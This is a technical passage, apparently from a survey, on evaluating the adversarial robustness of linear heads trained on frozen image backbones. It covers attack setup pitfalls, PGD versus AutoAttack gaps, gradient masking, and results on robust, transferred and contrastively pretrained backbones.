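Freezing a backbone that contains batch-normalization layers requires putting it in evaluation mode as well as switching off its weight updates. These layers, found in many convolutional networks, rescale each feature by a mean and a variance. In evaluation mode, they use the averages stored during pretraining. In training mode, they compute both numbers from the current batch and update the stored averages, so the backbone changes with every batch and an image's features depend on the other images in its batch. Retraining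 these layers along with the head, as Shafahi and colleagues did with the last one in an experiment on robust networks, tests slightly different features from the original ones.

The opposite mistake is to block gradients altogether. Deep-learning software has a mode that saves memory by not recording what it needs to compute gradients. This mode works for natural head training, but adversarial probing needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and that gradient must pass through the backbone. Without it, PGD either crashes or returns an image with at most random noise added.

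Images also need resizing and normalizing before they reach the backbone. Hua and colleagues include both steps in the attacked model, because an attacker submits an ordinary image and has no access to the preprocessed version. Attacking after resizing would give the attacker more values to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but enlarging it to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet input size, gives it 150,528. The attacker could then set 49 times as many values and draw fine patterns that no 32 × 32 image could produce. Attacking after normalization would weaken the attack. ImageNet preprocessing divides each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so a budget of 8/255 in normalized units changes the real pixels by only about 1.8/255, which makes the classifier look far more robust than it is.

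Input size also affects clean and robust accuracy. Nern and colleagues fitted natural heads for CIFAR-10 on a robust ImageNet backbone and attacked them at 1/255, a budget they kept small because enlarging such images creates blocks of constant colour. With inputs enlarged to 256 × 256, the classifier had 92% clean and 16% robust accuracy. At 128 × 128 it had 86% and 57%, and at 64 × 64 it had 64% and 48%. Comparing backbones at a single input size therefore partly measures how well they handle enlarged images.

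Robust accuracy should be reported at both the backbone's pretraining budget and the head's training budget. The robust backbones that Hua and colleagues used were pretrained with perturbations of up to 4/255, but the heads were trained at 8/255. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, an adversarially trained head on one of these backbones kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and only 30.9% at 8/255. The second number alone would make the features look poor, although they were not pretrained against perturbations that large. A standard backbone has no adversarial pretraining budget to match, so a sweep from well below 1/255 up to 8/255 is more informative than a single result of zero accuracy at 8/255.

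### The algorithm

Suppose the frozen backbone g includes the preprocessing. The experimenter chooses a budget ε, an attack step size α, a number of attack steps T and a strength λ for weight decay, which penalises large weights in the head. Adversarial linear probing runs as follows.

1. Fill W with small random values.
2. Take a batch of training images x with labels y, draw a random δ within the budget, and clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
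3. Repeat T times: compute the gradient of L(Wg(x+δ), y) with respect to δ, move each value of δ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip δ to the budget and x + δ to the pixel range.
4. Compute z = g(x+δ), treat it as a constant, and take one gradient step on L(Wz, y) + (λ/2)‖W‖² with respect to W.
5. Continue with new batches until the epoch, a full pass over the training images, is complete. Then attack the validation images against the current W, and store W if its robust accuracy is the highest so far.
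6. After the last epoch, attack the test images against the stored W, using a stronger attack than in step 3.

Step 4 treats the worst δ as fixed, even though it depends on W. If the attack finds the exact worst δ, this does no harm, because the gradient at that δ is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, and subgradients are enough to minimise a convex function.

Hua and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. When Shafahi and colleagues trained on adversarial images, they used three steps of 3/255 at a budget of 5/255. In both cases the steps add up to almost the full width of the allowed interval, so a poor random starting point does not confine the attack to one side.

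A single attack step may be enough for training, although the test attack still needs many. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared PGD with FGSM, which takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, and found no significant difference for linear probing. In a two-stage procedure that trains first the head and then the whole network, using PGD in both stages raised robust accuracy by only 0.08 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, but took 4.2 times as long. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues saw single-step training fail when they trained entire networks. A likely reason is that a network with trainable weights can change its loss surface so that one step no longer finds the harmful perturbations, whereas a linear head on frozen features has little room to do so.

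A head can be trained only on attacked images or with TRADES, a common alternative that adds to the clean loss a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions before and after the attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained heads with both methods for 50 epochs. On the four robust backbones at the top of its ranking, TRADES did better on three under one way of combining the scores and on two under another, so neither method is clearly better. TRADES loses the convexity guarantee because its penalty can rise and then fall as the head's weights are scaled up. The predictions on the clean and attacked images can first move apart and then agree again with near certainty.

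### Learning rate and early stopping

Hua and colleagues tried four base learning rates for the head, from 0.05 to 1, each with four weight-decay strengths from 0 to 0.01. The highest rate they tried for full fine-tuning was 0.005. The head rates that performed best in validation were the lowest, 0.05, on CIFAR-10 and the highest, 1, on Stanford Dogs and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

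If the best learning rate in a grid is at its edge, a better one may lie outside the grid. Convexity rules out bad local minima, but the head trains for a fixed number of epochs, between 20 and 60 in these experiments, so the learning rate affects how close it gets to the optimum. This matters most for a standard backbone, where low robust accuracy could come from either an incomplete learning rate search or a lack of robust features.

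Hua and colleagues also used early stopping, keeping the weights from the epoch with the best validation performance, because adversarial training often overfits. On Stanford Dogs, a method that inserted small trainable modules into the backbone did overfit, but the linear head did not, which they suggest is because its features never change. Early stopping is therefore mostly a precaution for a probe, but it makes the validation score optimistic. Their validation set for CUB-200 had 600 images, so an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Selecting the best result across 16 settings and 60 epochs favors scores that are high by chance, so only a separate test set gives a fair estimate.

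### What the attack costs

Training a natural head on stored features, as *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) also does, takes little compute. The main drawback is losing data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that gives each epoch slightly different images. Shafahi and colleagues also gave up augmentation when they stored features from a robust CIFAR-100 backbone for another purpose. They had found that augmenting an image moved its features by an average distance of about 5.5, too far for the stored features to substitute for the new ones.

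In adversarial probing, every batch needs a fresh attack. With seven attack steps, each image needs seven forward and seven backward passes through the backbone, plus one more forward pass for the update. If a backward pass to the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass, 20 epochs take the equivalent of roughly 300 forward passes per image, compared with one when the features are stored. A search over 16 settings multiplies this by 16, while natural heads can all share the same stored features. Training so few weights saves memory but hardly reduces this computation.

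Starting from a trained natural head is a reasonable way to save compute, because the head has already learned the clean task and the convex objective has the same minimum wherever training starts. Stored features are also enough to rule out wiring errors before the compute-intensive run, since a natural head trained through the full pipeline without augmentation should match one trained on those features.

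### Weight decay and the loss gap

Nern and colleagues measured how weight decay changes the gap between clean and worst-case cross-entropy for six combinations of robust backbone and task, including the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. All six use natural heads and a penalty strength of 0.01. The tasks include Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Intel Image, which consists of photographs of six kinds of scene.

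| Backbone's training data | Target task | Longest row of W, without → with penalty | Loss gap, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4.4 → 2.1 | 0.74 → 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 4.6 → 2.3 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 3.1 → 2.2 | 0.47 → 0.38 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 → 1.4 | 4.14 → 3.57 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.0 → 1.5 | 9.4 → 7.3 |
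| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1.4 → 1.2 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

The gap shrank in five of the six cases and stayed the same in the other, while the weights shrank proportionally more in all six. For example, on ImageNet features for CIFAR-10, the longest row of weights shrank by 26% and the gap by only 14%. The penalty helps, but the gap on Fashion-MNIST is still very large at 7.3, and most of it comes from the features.

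Robust accuracy on validation images is a better basis for choosing the penalty than the loss gap, since a smaller gap need not mean higher robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues searched over weight decay values and found that a non-zero value worked best on all five datasets, with 0.01 best on three and 0.001 on two.

### PGD and AutoAttack on the same heads

Even a correctly set up attack can be too weak to measure robustness accurately, and linear heads seem especially prone to overestimates. On a robust Swin vision transformer, Hua and colleagues' CIFAR-10 head had 37.30% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and 26.6% under AutoAttack, both with a budget of 8/255. The table compares adversarially trained heads with networks whose weights were all adversarially fine-tuned.

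| Dataset | Trainable part | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Head only | 37.30% | 26.6% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | All weights | 59.12% | 54.9% | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Head only | 25.46% | 18.4% | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | All weights | 35.62% | 31.8% | 3.8 |
| Stanford Dogs | Head only | 45.45% | 30.9% | 14.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | All weights | 24.79% | 20.1% | 4.7 |

On all three datasets the head loses more accuracy than the fully trained network when the attack gets stronger. On Stanford Dogs this drops linear probing from first under PGD-10 to fifth under AutoAttack among the six training methods that started with a random head. Hua and colleagues attribute its poor AutoAttack result to the backbone's pretraining at only 4/255. That can't be the whole explanation, because both attacks used 8/255 and linear probing still came first under PGD-10. AutoAttack differs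 from PGD-10 in its losses, number of steps and mix of methods. These results don't isolate which difference mattered, but they show that a short PGD test can favour a probe over competing methods.

AutoAttack leaves less room for improvement on conventional robust models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that an ensemble of 17 attacks and one strong attack gave results within 1% of each other on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences. But those models were adversarially trained and have comparatively well-behaved gradients. AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of defences that use randomness or combine scores in unusual ways by a much larger margin.

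### How a deeper head can imitate robustness

A linear probe extends naturally to a small non-linear network on the frozen features. Shafahi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with an ImageNet backbone, adding hidden layers of 2,048 units and training them on clean images. With a standard backbone and a perturbation budget of 5/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was practically zero for the linear head, 0.03% with one hidden layer, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five.

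Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the last figure reflected a failed attack rather than robust information in standard features that a linear head could not extract. A deep head can fit its training images perfectly and become so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the same effect that Croce and Hein found in heads with large weights. PGD then stops moving although a harmful perturbation may be nearby, a problem called gradient masking.

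Shafahi and colleagues repeated the test with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores directly. The derivative of the difference between two scores is 1 with respect to one score and −1 with respect to the other, however confident the head is. Under a 20-step attack with this loss, accuracy on the standard backbone fell to 0.00%. The deeper heads on a robust backbone stayed robust under the same attack.

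A more general way to check an attack is to plant an adversarial example and test whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by fitting a linear head to frozen features. For one test image, they sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its boundary. They then train a two-class linear head to separate the features of the two groups perfectly, and rescale its weights so that its scores have the same range as the original ones. Every boundary point is now an adversarial example for the clean image, so an attack that finds none is too weak. They also run a purely random search with about as many tries, because passing the test is weak evidence for an attack if random search passes too.

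The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. The test needs hardly any new code for a linear probe. A reliable evaluation must pass it, but passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is reliable, because the original head may be harder to attack than the planted one.

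### Heads on every layer: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the best-known claim of robustness from linear heads on ordinary networks in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They froze a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear head to each intermediate layer. Perturbations of 8/255 that fooled the final classifier barely affected the heads on most earlier layers. For example, when the network misclassified a perturbed image of a dog as a car, the features halfway through the network were still mostly dog-like.

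This does not make the earlier features robust. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the head on a single layer, that head's accuracy dropped to zero. But they found that perturbations against early, middle and late layers differ, so they tried combining the heads to force an attacker to fool many layers at once. Their combination rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each head's highest score from all its scores. It then subtracts from each class the highest value that any head now gives it, and finally takes the third-highest remaining value for each class, so that no single confident head can dominate. On networks with ordinary inputs, CrossMax kept some accuracy under perturbations of 5/255, while the last layer alone and a simple average both lost theirs at around 3/255.

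Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained all the network's weights, not just new heads, to get their headline results. They gave the network four versions of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They reported that a combination of several such networks, trained without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was above the best on the RobustBench leaderboard.

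*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained versions of the defence with its official code because the largest models were not public. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results in the defence's code repository. But the original attack passed the planted-example test in only 60% of cases, and plots of the loss showed sharp random spikes that would mislead any gradient method.

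They then strengthened the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they computed the perturbations with a plain average in place of CrossMax and then tested them on the real defence. Averaging the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation) lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The best combination of their attacks lowered accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each dataset.

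The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. It ran several attack stages in sequence and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the perturbations could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the permitted size, and argued that the defence retained some robustness under a proper budget. The percentages above come from the corrected version. They are consistent with Fort's claim, but not with the greater robustness originally claimed for the defence. To prevent this error from recurring, Zhang and colleagues used one script to save the attacked images and another to check them against the original defence and data.

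The earlier result at 5/255 is the most relevant to frozen features because those networks had no multi-resolution training. That test also used CrossMax, which Zhang and colleagues showed masks gradients, so the apparent gain needs to be tested with a stronger attack before anyone can rely on it. The 11% that survived on CIFAR-10 came from networks in which every weight had adapted to noisy inputs.

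Randomness causes the same problem with a single head. Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained heads on frozen features from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, and reported 46.0% under AutoAttack for a head with a non-linear attention layer. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a simple evaluation that averages over the random noise could lower this to 17.3%. Keeping the noise fixed, as the later paper did for its own linear probe, removes the problem.

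### Attacks that need only the public backbone

Many classifiers combine a downloadable backbone with a private head, and an attacker can target them without access to the head. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested one such attack, by Rezaei and colleagues. It searches for a perturbation that pushes the penultimate features towards a target vector with one entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere. Close to that target, each class's score is about 1,000 times its weight on that one feature, so almost any linear head will pick the same class for every image perturbed this way.

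Chin and colleagues computed the perturbations on a public ResNet-18 and tried them on models for five datasets. The attack fooled models with only a new last layer on 86% to 96% of the images they had classified correctly. For fully fine-tuned models, the rate ranged from 14% on a flower dataset to 89% on Stanford Dogs. The perturbation budget was 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, almost 13 times 8/255, so these figures are not comparable with the others in this section. The images were still recognizable, however, since networks of the same architecture trained from scratch on the target data got only 3% to 7% of them wrong.

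In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave their attack a simpler goal, to turn the feature vector as far as possible from its clean direction. They tested 352 models built on 21 backbones trained on images without labels. The attack was nearly as successful as one with full access to the model, and it was most effective against models in which only the final classification layers were new. It also beat an attack that could only query the model, but the comparison is unfair because that attack had ten queries per image, and Arakelyan and colleagues give 1,000 to 100,000 as the usual range.

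A backbone-only attack also provides a check on the main evaluation. An attacker with full access can always submit the backbone-only perturbations, so accuracy should not be higher under the full attack than under the backbone-only attack. If it is, the gradients through the head are a poor guide for the search. Passing this check does not show that the full attack is strong, because a robust head may ignore the features that a backbone-only attack moves most.

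### Judging a reported number

- The report should state the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and the backbone's own training budget, and give the clean accuracy of the same head.
- The attack should change the original pixels, before resizing and normalization, and use gradients through the head under test.
- At least one attack should use a loss that does not saturate. If the model contains randomness, the attack should average over it.
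- Accuracy should fall to chance as the budget grows. At an L-infinity budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so anything better than chance means that the attack has failed.
- A separate script should confirm that the saved images are within the budget.
- The number of test images should suit the size of the claim. At 11% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error is about three points.
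- A low result on a standard backbone should come with a high one from the same code on a robust backbone, and with a hyperparameter search whose best values lie inside the grid.

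## Results on adversarially trained backbones

Adversarial training fits the backbone and its head together, and the original head's robust accuracy is a benchmark for any replacement. The simplest experiment discards that head and trains a new one on unperturbed images from the same dataset.

### Refitting the head on the same data

Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layers of two adversarially trained networks: Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network trained with the same recipe. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained only those on clean images. Before retraining, the networks had 45.84% and 22.76% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Retraining only the final layers did not lower these figures, and retraining the linear layer together with the last batch-normalization block raised them slightly. When more blocks were retrained,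 robust accuracy suddenly dropped. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the robustness of these networks comes mainly from their deep features.

These networks are weak by current standards, with robust accuracy far below the 75.28% that the best RobustBench model in Bunzel's survey reaches under AutoAttack. The older results are still useful for comparing heads on the same backbone, but they don't show how robust a probe could be today.

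Two networks are also a small sample. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested whether the finding generalizes and found that in most cases it does not. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at five L2 budgets, and took robust ImageNet networks from earlier work. They then fitted new heads on clean images for 15 epochs and attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at the budget used to train its backbone. The table shows some of their results.

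| Dataset and network | L2 budget | Clean accuracy, original → new head | Robust accuracy, original → new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 63.68% → 64.16% | 36.07% → 36.67% |
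| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 57.97% → 57.60% | 22.50% → 21.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3 | 37.41% → 46.03% | 9.54% → 4.05% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 73.16% → 73.19% | 63.41% → 62.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% |

The new head makes little difference at the smallest budget. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, it gains 8.44 points of clean accuracy but loses 14.14 points of robust accuracy, more than 60% of the original head's robust accuracy. The losses on ImageNet are smaller, but the same L2 budget is also much milder there. An L2 perturbation of 3, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2/255 on a 224 × 224 image and about 14/255 on a CIFAR image.

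### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of layers to reset cannot easily explain the disagreement. Carletti and colleagues reset only the linear layer. Shafahi and colleagues also reset a batch-normalization block in one version and still lost no robustness, even though the extra trainable weights should have made robustness easier to lose during natural training.

Training length is also an unlikely cause. Shafahi and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, or about 50 epochs if each batch had 128 images, while Carletti and colleagues trained for 15 epochs. Longer training on clean images should make a head rely more on brittle features, so this difference would also predict the opposite of the observed gap. However, Shafahi and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, which may have offset some of the extra steps.

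The remaining factors are the norm and the budget. Every perturbation within 8/255 in L-infinity has an L2 length of at most 1.74, which lies between two budgets at which Carletti and colleagues found clear losses on CIFAR-10. But this comparison exaggerates the L-infinity attacker's strength, because an L2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can use all the same perturbations and can also concentrate the change on a few pixels.

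It is better to compare networks by how much clean accuracy they lost in adversarial training, because this loss limits how much a natural head can recover. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.25% clean accuracy, close to the 88.34% of the ResNet-18 trained at an L2 budget of 0.5, which lost only 1.14 points of robust accuracy with a new head. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network has 59.87% clean accuracy, between those of the ResNet-18s trained at budgets of 0.5 and 1. New heads changed the robust accuracy of those two ResNet-18s by +0.60 and −1.06 points.

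So the two papers' results probably agree where their conditions are similar, and the large losses appear at budgets harsher than those Shafahi and colleagues tested. This is a conjecture, since the architectures also differ. Fitting heads with the same recipe on backbones trained at L-infinity budgets from mild to harsh would test it directly.

The backbone did not change, so the extra clean accuracy must come from class information that was already in g(x) and that the original head largely ignored. The losses at large budgets show that this information is easier for an attacker to manipulate. Carletti and colleagues suggest that it may be left over from early in training, when the attack was too weak to produce informative perturbations.

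A robust backbone can therefore contain brittle directions as well as robust ones, and natural training does not penalize the head for using the brittle ones. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 3, a naturally trained head reaches 8.71% accuracy, while another linear head on the same backbone reaches 22.85% under the same attack. Testing only the natural head would therefore understate how much robustness a linear head can extract from this backbone.

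### Moving the head to a new dataset

Most practical uses of a frozen backbone involve a new task. Shafahi and colleagues trained heads on clean examples for several such tasks, so all the robustness in the next table comes from the backbone's pretraining.

| Backbone's training data | Target task | Budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
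| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The same 50 classes | 8/255 | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 50 classes | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The new heads inherited some robustness from the backbone, but less than adversarial training from scratch provided. A ResNet-50 that Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained from scratch on enlarged CIFAR-10 images had 53.11% robust accuracy at 5/255, more than twice that of the ImageNet backbone with a new head. On CIFAR-100, the model trained from scratch had 29.54% and the one with a new head had 15.21%. However, the models with new heads had considerably better clean accuracy, and training the heads required no attacks.

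The experiment with two halves of CIFAR-100 isolates the effect of new classes, because all the images come from the same dataset. Moving from familiar to unfamiliar classes reduced clean accuracy by a tenth and robust accuracy by more than a third. Shafahi and colleagues averaged the results for the two halves to get 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and judged that this matched a network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-100. But the comparison favours their heads, which were each tested on a 50-class problem, while the network was tested on all 100 classes.

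Shafahi and colleagues compared a natural head on the frozen robust ImageNet backbone with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, varying the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. With very few images, the head had higher clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust but took about three times as much compute.

For the first transfer in the table, Nern and colleagues later fitted a natural head that had 42.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 17.70% for the older head, and nearly the same clean accuracy. Much of the gap probably comes from the backbones. With a new head for CIFAR-100 itself, their backbone had 46.8% robust accuracy, about twice the older network's 22.76%. The newer transfer head thus kept about 90% of its backbone's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the older one kept about 78%.

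Some of the gap may also come from the attack. Nern and colleagues used 20 PGD steps of 5.6/255 each, a size they chose because it gave the highest sensitivity scores. The step size that moves the features furthest may not be the best one for changing the classifier's decision, so an AutoAttack result could be noticeably lower.

### Distribution shift and the sensitivity score

Nern and colleagues repeated the experiment on other datasets and with an ImageNet backbone. They attacked the ImageNet backbone at only 1/255, so the robust accuracies in the table are comparable only between tasks that share a backbone.

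| Backbone's training data | Target task | Budget | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 2.11 | 84.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 8/255 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% |
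| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1/255 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The ImageNet backbone's most extreme result is on Fashion-MNIST, where the head classifies unaltered images well, but a change of one brightness level per pixel value fools it on every image. Under attack, the features move 42 times as far as they do on ImageNet, where the sensitivity score is 1.27. On the Intel photographs of natural and urban scenes, which look much more like ImageNet, the score is only about twice as high as on ImageNet, and the head keeps 94% of its clean accuracy.

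Adversarial training thus made this backbone stable around images like those it was trained on, but not around small greyscale images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on clean Fashion-MNIST images, it reached 63.5% robust accuracy, which shows that the task is feasible at this budget. They fitted only natural heads to the frozen features, so an adversarial head might also do better than 0%.

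The sensitivity score ranks the three tasks correctly for the ImageNet backbone, but not for the CIFAR-100 one. On the CIFAR-100 backbone, Fashion-MNIST has about twice the score of CIFAR-10, yet its head keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (67% compared with 60%). The score also changed little with input size. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to only 128 × 128 for the ImageNet backbone more than tripled robust accuracy, but lowered the score just from 15.7 to 12.7. A score far above the one on the pretraining data is a useful warning, but it poorly predicts how robust a head will be.

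Switching datasets changes the classes, image style and resolution all at once, so Nern and colleagues also kept the CIFAR-100 task and degraded its images, fitting a new head at each level. The table compares results on the original images with those at the heaviest level of each type of degradation.

| Images | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
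| Gaussian noise | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Zoom blur | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

Noise and blur reduced clean accuracy by almost the same amount, but blur reduced robust accuracy by nearly twice as much as noise did. The sensitivity score rose by 14% for noise and by 43% for blur, so here it provided information that clean accuracy did not. Good clean accuracy on a new kind of image is therefore weak evidence that robustness has also transferred.

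### When a linear probe beats full fine-tuning

Hua and colleagues trained both the heads and the fully fine-tuned networks against attacks, which makes the comparison between them fairer. They used two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, that others had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. The table below gives results for PGD-10 at 8/255. Its last column shows the gap in robust accuracy between the adversarial head and a natural head, as a share of the adversarial head's robust accuracy. Caltech256 contains photographs of objects in 256 categories.

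| Target task | Backbone | Natural head | Adversarial head | Adversarial full fine-tuning | Share from adversarial head training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | Swin | 47.10% | 54.47% | 49.13% | 13.5% |
| Caltech256 | ViT | 32.72% | 48.22% | 36.68% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin | 21.91% | 37.30% | 59.12% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 19.87% | 35.81% | 51.62% | 44.5% |

On Caltech256, the linear probe beats full fine-tuning with both backbones, even though fine-tuning can adjust every weight. On CIFAR-10, the probe trails full fine-tuning by 16 to 22 points. The Caltech256 result partly holds under AutoAttack at 4/255, a stronger test. The Swin probe still beats full fine-tuning by 65.7% to 62.6%, but three methods that train a small part of the backbone or a few added weights do slightly better.

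Hua and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which only about 13% of the probe's robustness came from adversarial head training. In the other three rows the share is 32% to 45%, so a natural head can leave much of the available robustness unused. By contrast, when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all of Swin on clean Caltech256 images, robust accuracy was 0.16%, so practically all of the 49.13% reached by full adversarial fine-tuning came from the adversarial training.

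The 7 to 16 points that an adversarial head adds also depend on pretraining, because the head can only reweight features that the frozen backbone already computes. The shares therefore show how much of the backbone's robustness a user gets with a naturally trained head, and how much more the user recovers by training the head adversarially.

To predict which tasks suit a probe, Hua and colleagues measured the relative difference in clean accuracy between a natural head and natural full fine-tuning. They compared it with the relative difference in robust accuracy between the adversarial versions of the two methods. For Swin on CIFAR-10, the natural head was 8% less accurate than natural full fine-tuning, and the adversarial head was 37% less robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. On Caltech256, the natural head was only 3% less accurate, and the adversarial head was 11% more robust.

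The two ratios had a correlation of 0.896 across 51 models and five datasets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every fine-tuned model on a dataset was paired with every probe. Eleven CIFAR-10 models, for example, produced 30 points that are far from independent. The pattern is still useful, because two natural training runs take much less compute than two adversarial ones and give an early indication of whether the frozen features suit the task.

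The probe does best on Stanford Dogs, which is also the dataset where the budget matters most. At the backbone's own budget of 4/255, the adversarial head reaches 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any other method that starts from a random head. The next best method, which inserts small trainable modules called adapters into the backbone, reaches 68.5%, and full fine-tuning reaches 42.5%. At 8/255, adapters do better, reaching 36.3% to the head's 30.9%.

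The pretraining budget, which Hua and colleagues blame for this reversal, probably explains only part of it, since every method loses about half its accuracy at 8/255 (58% for the head, 53% for full fine-tuning and 47% for the adapters).

Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy transfer. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone's pretraining probably included many of them, with breed labels. The adversarial head's 91.55% clean accuracy is therefore closer to a result on familiar data than on a new task. On CUB-200, a bird dataset and a more ordinary transfer, the adversarial head almost matches full fine-tuning on clean images (69.88% versus 70.83%) but trails it by 7 points under PGD-10.

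### Backbones pretrained without labels

Contrastive learning trains a backbone without labels. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to produce similar features for the two versions and different features for other images. The adversarial form perturbs the versions to make their features differ as much as possible, then trains the network to make those features similar again. The resulting backbone has no classification head, so a linear probe is the standard way to evaluate it.

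The methods differ mainly in what they perturb and how they alter the images. As Qi and Shah describe them, RoCL perturbs one of the two versions, and ACL, from the same year, perturbs both. AdvCL, from *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), perturbs the original, uncropped image. It also adds a version containing only fine detail and replaces the missing labels with clusters of another pretrained network's features.

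Early backbones of this kind needed an adversarial head. For RoCL, Qi and Shah list a gap of about 7 points between natural and adversarial heads. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) reports a similar gap for one of its variants on CIFAR-10, where PGD-20 accuracy was 40.00% with a natural head, 48.31% with an adversarial head and 51.73% after adversarial full fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues considered this dependence a drawback, because attacking the model during head training removes much of the convenience of a frozen backbone. With natural heads, AdvCL improved AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.44 points over earlier methods that train without labels.

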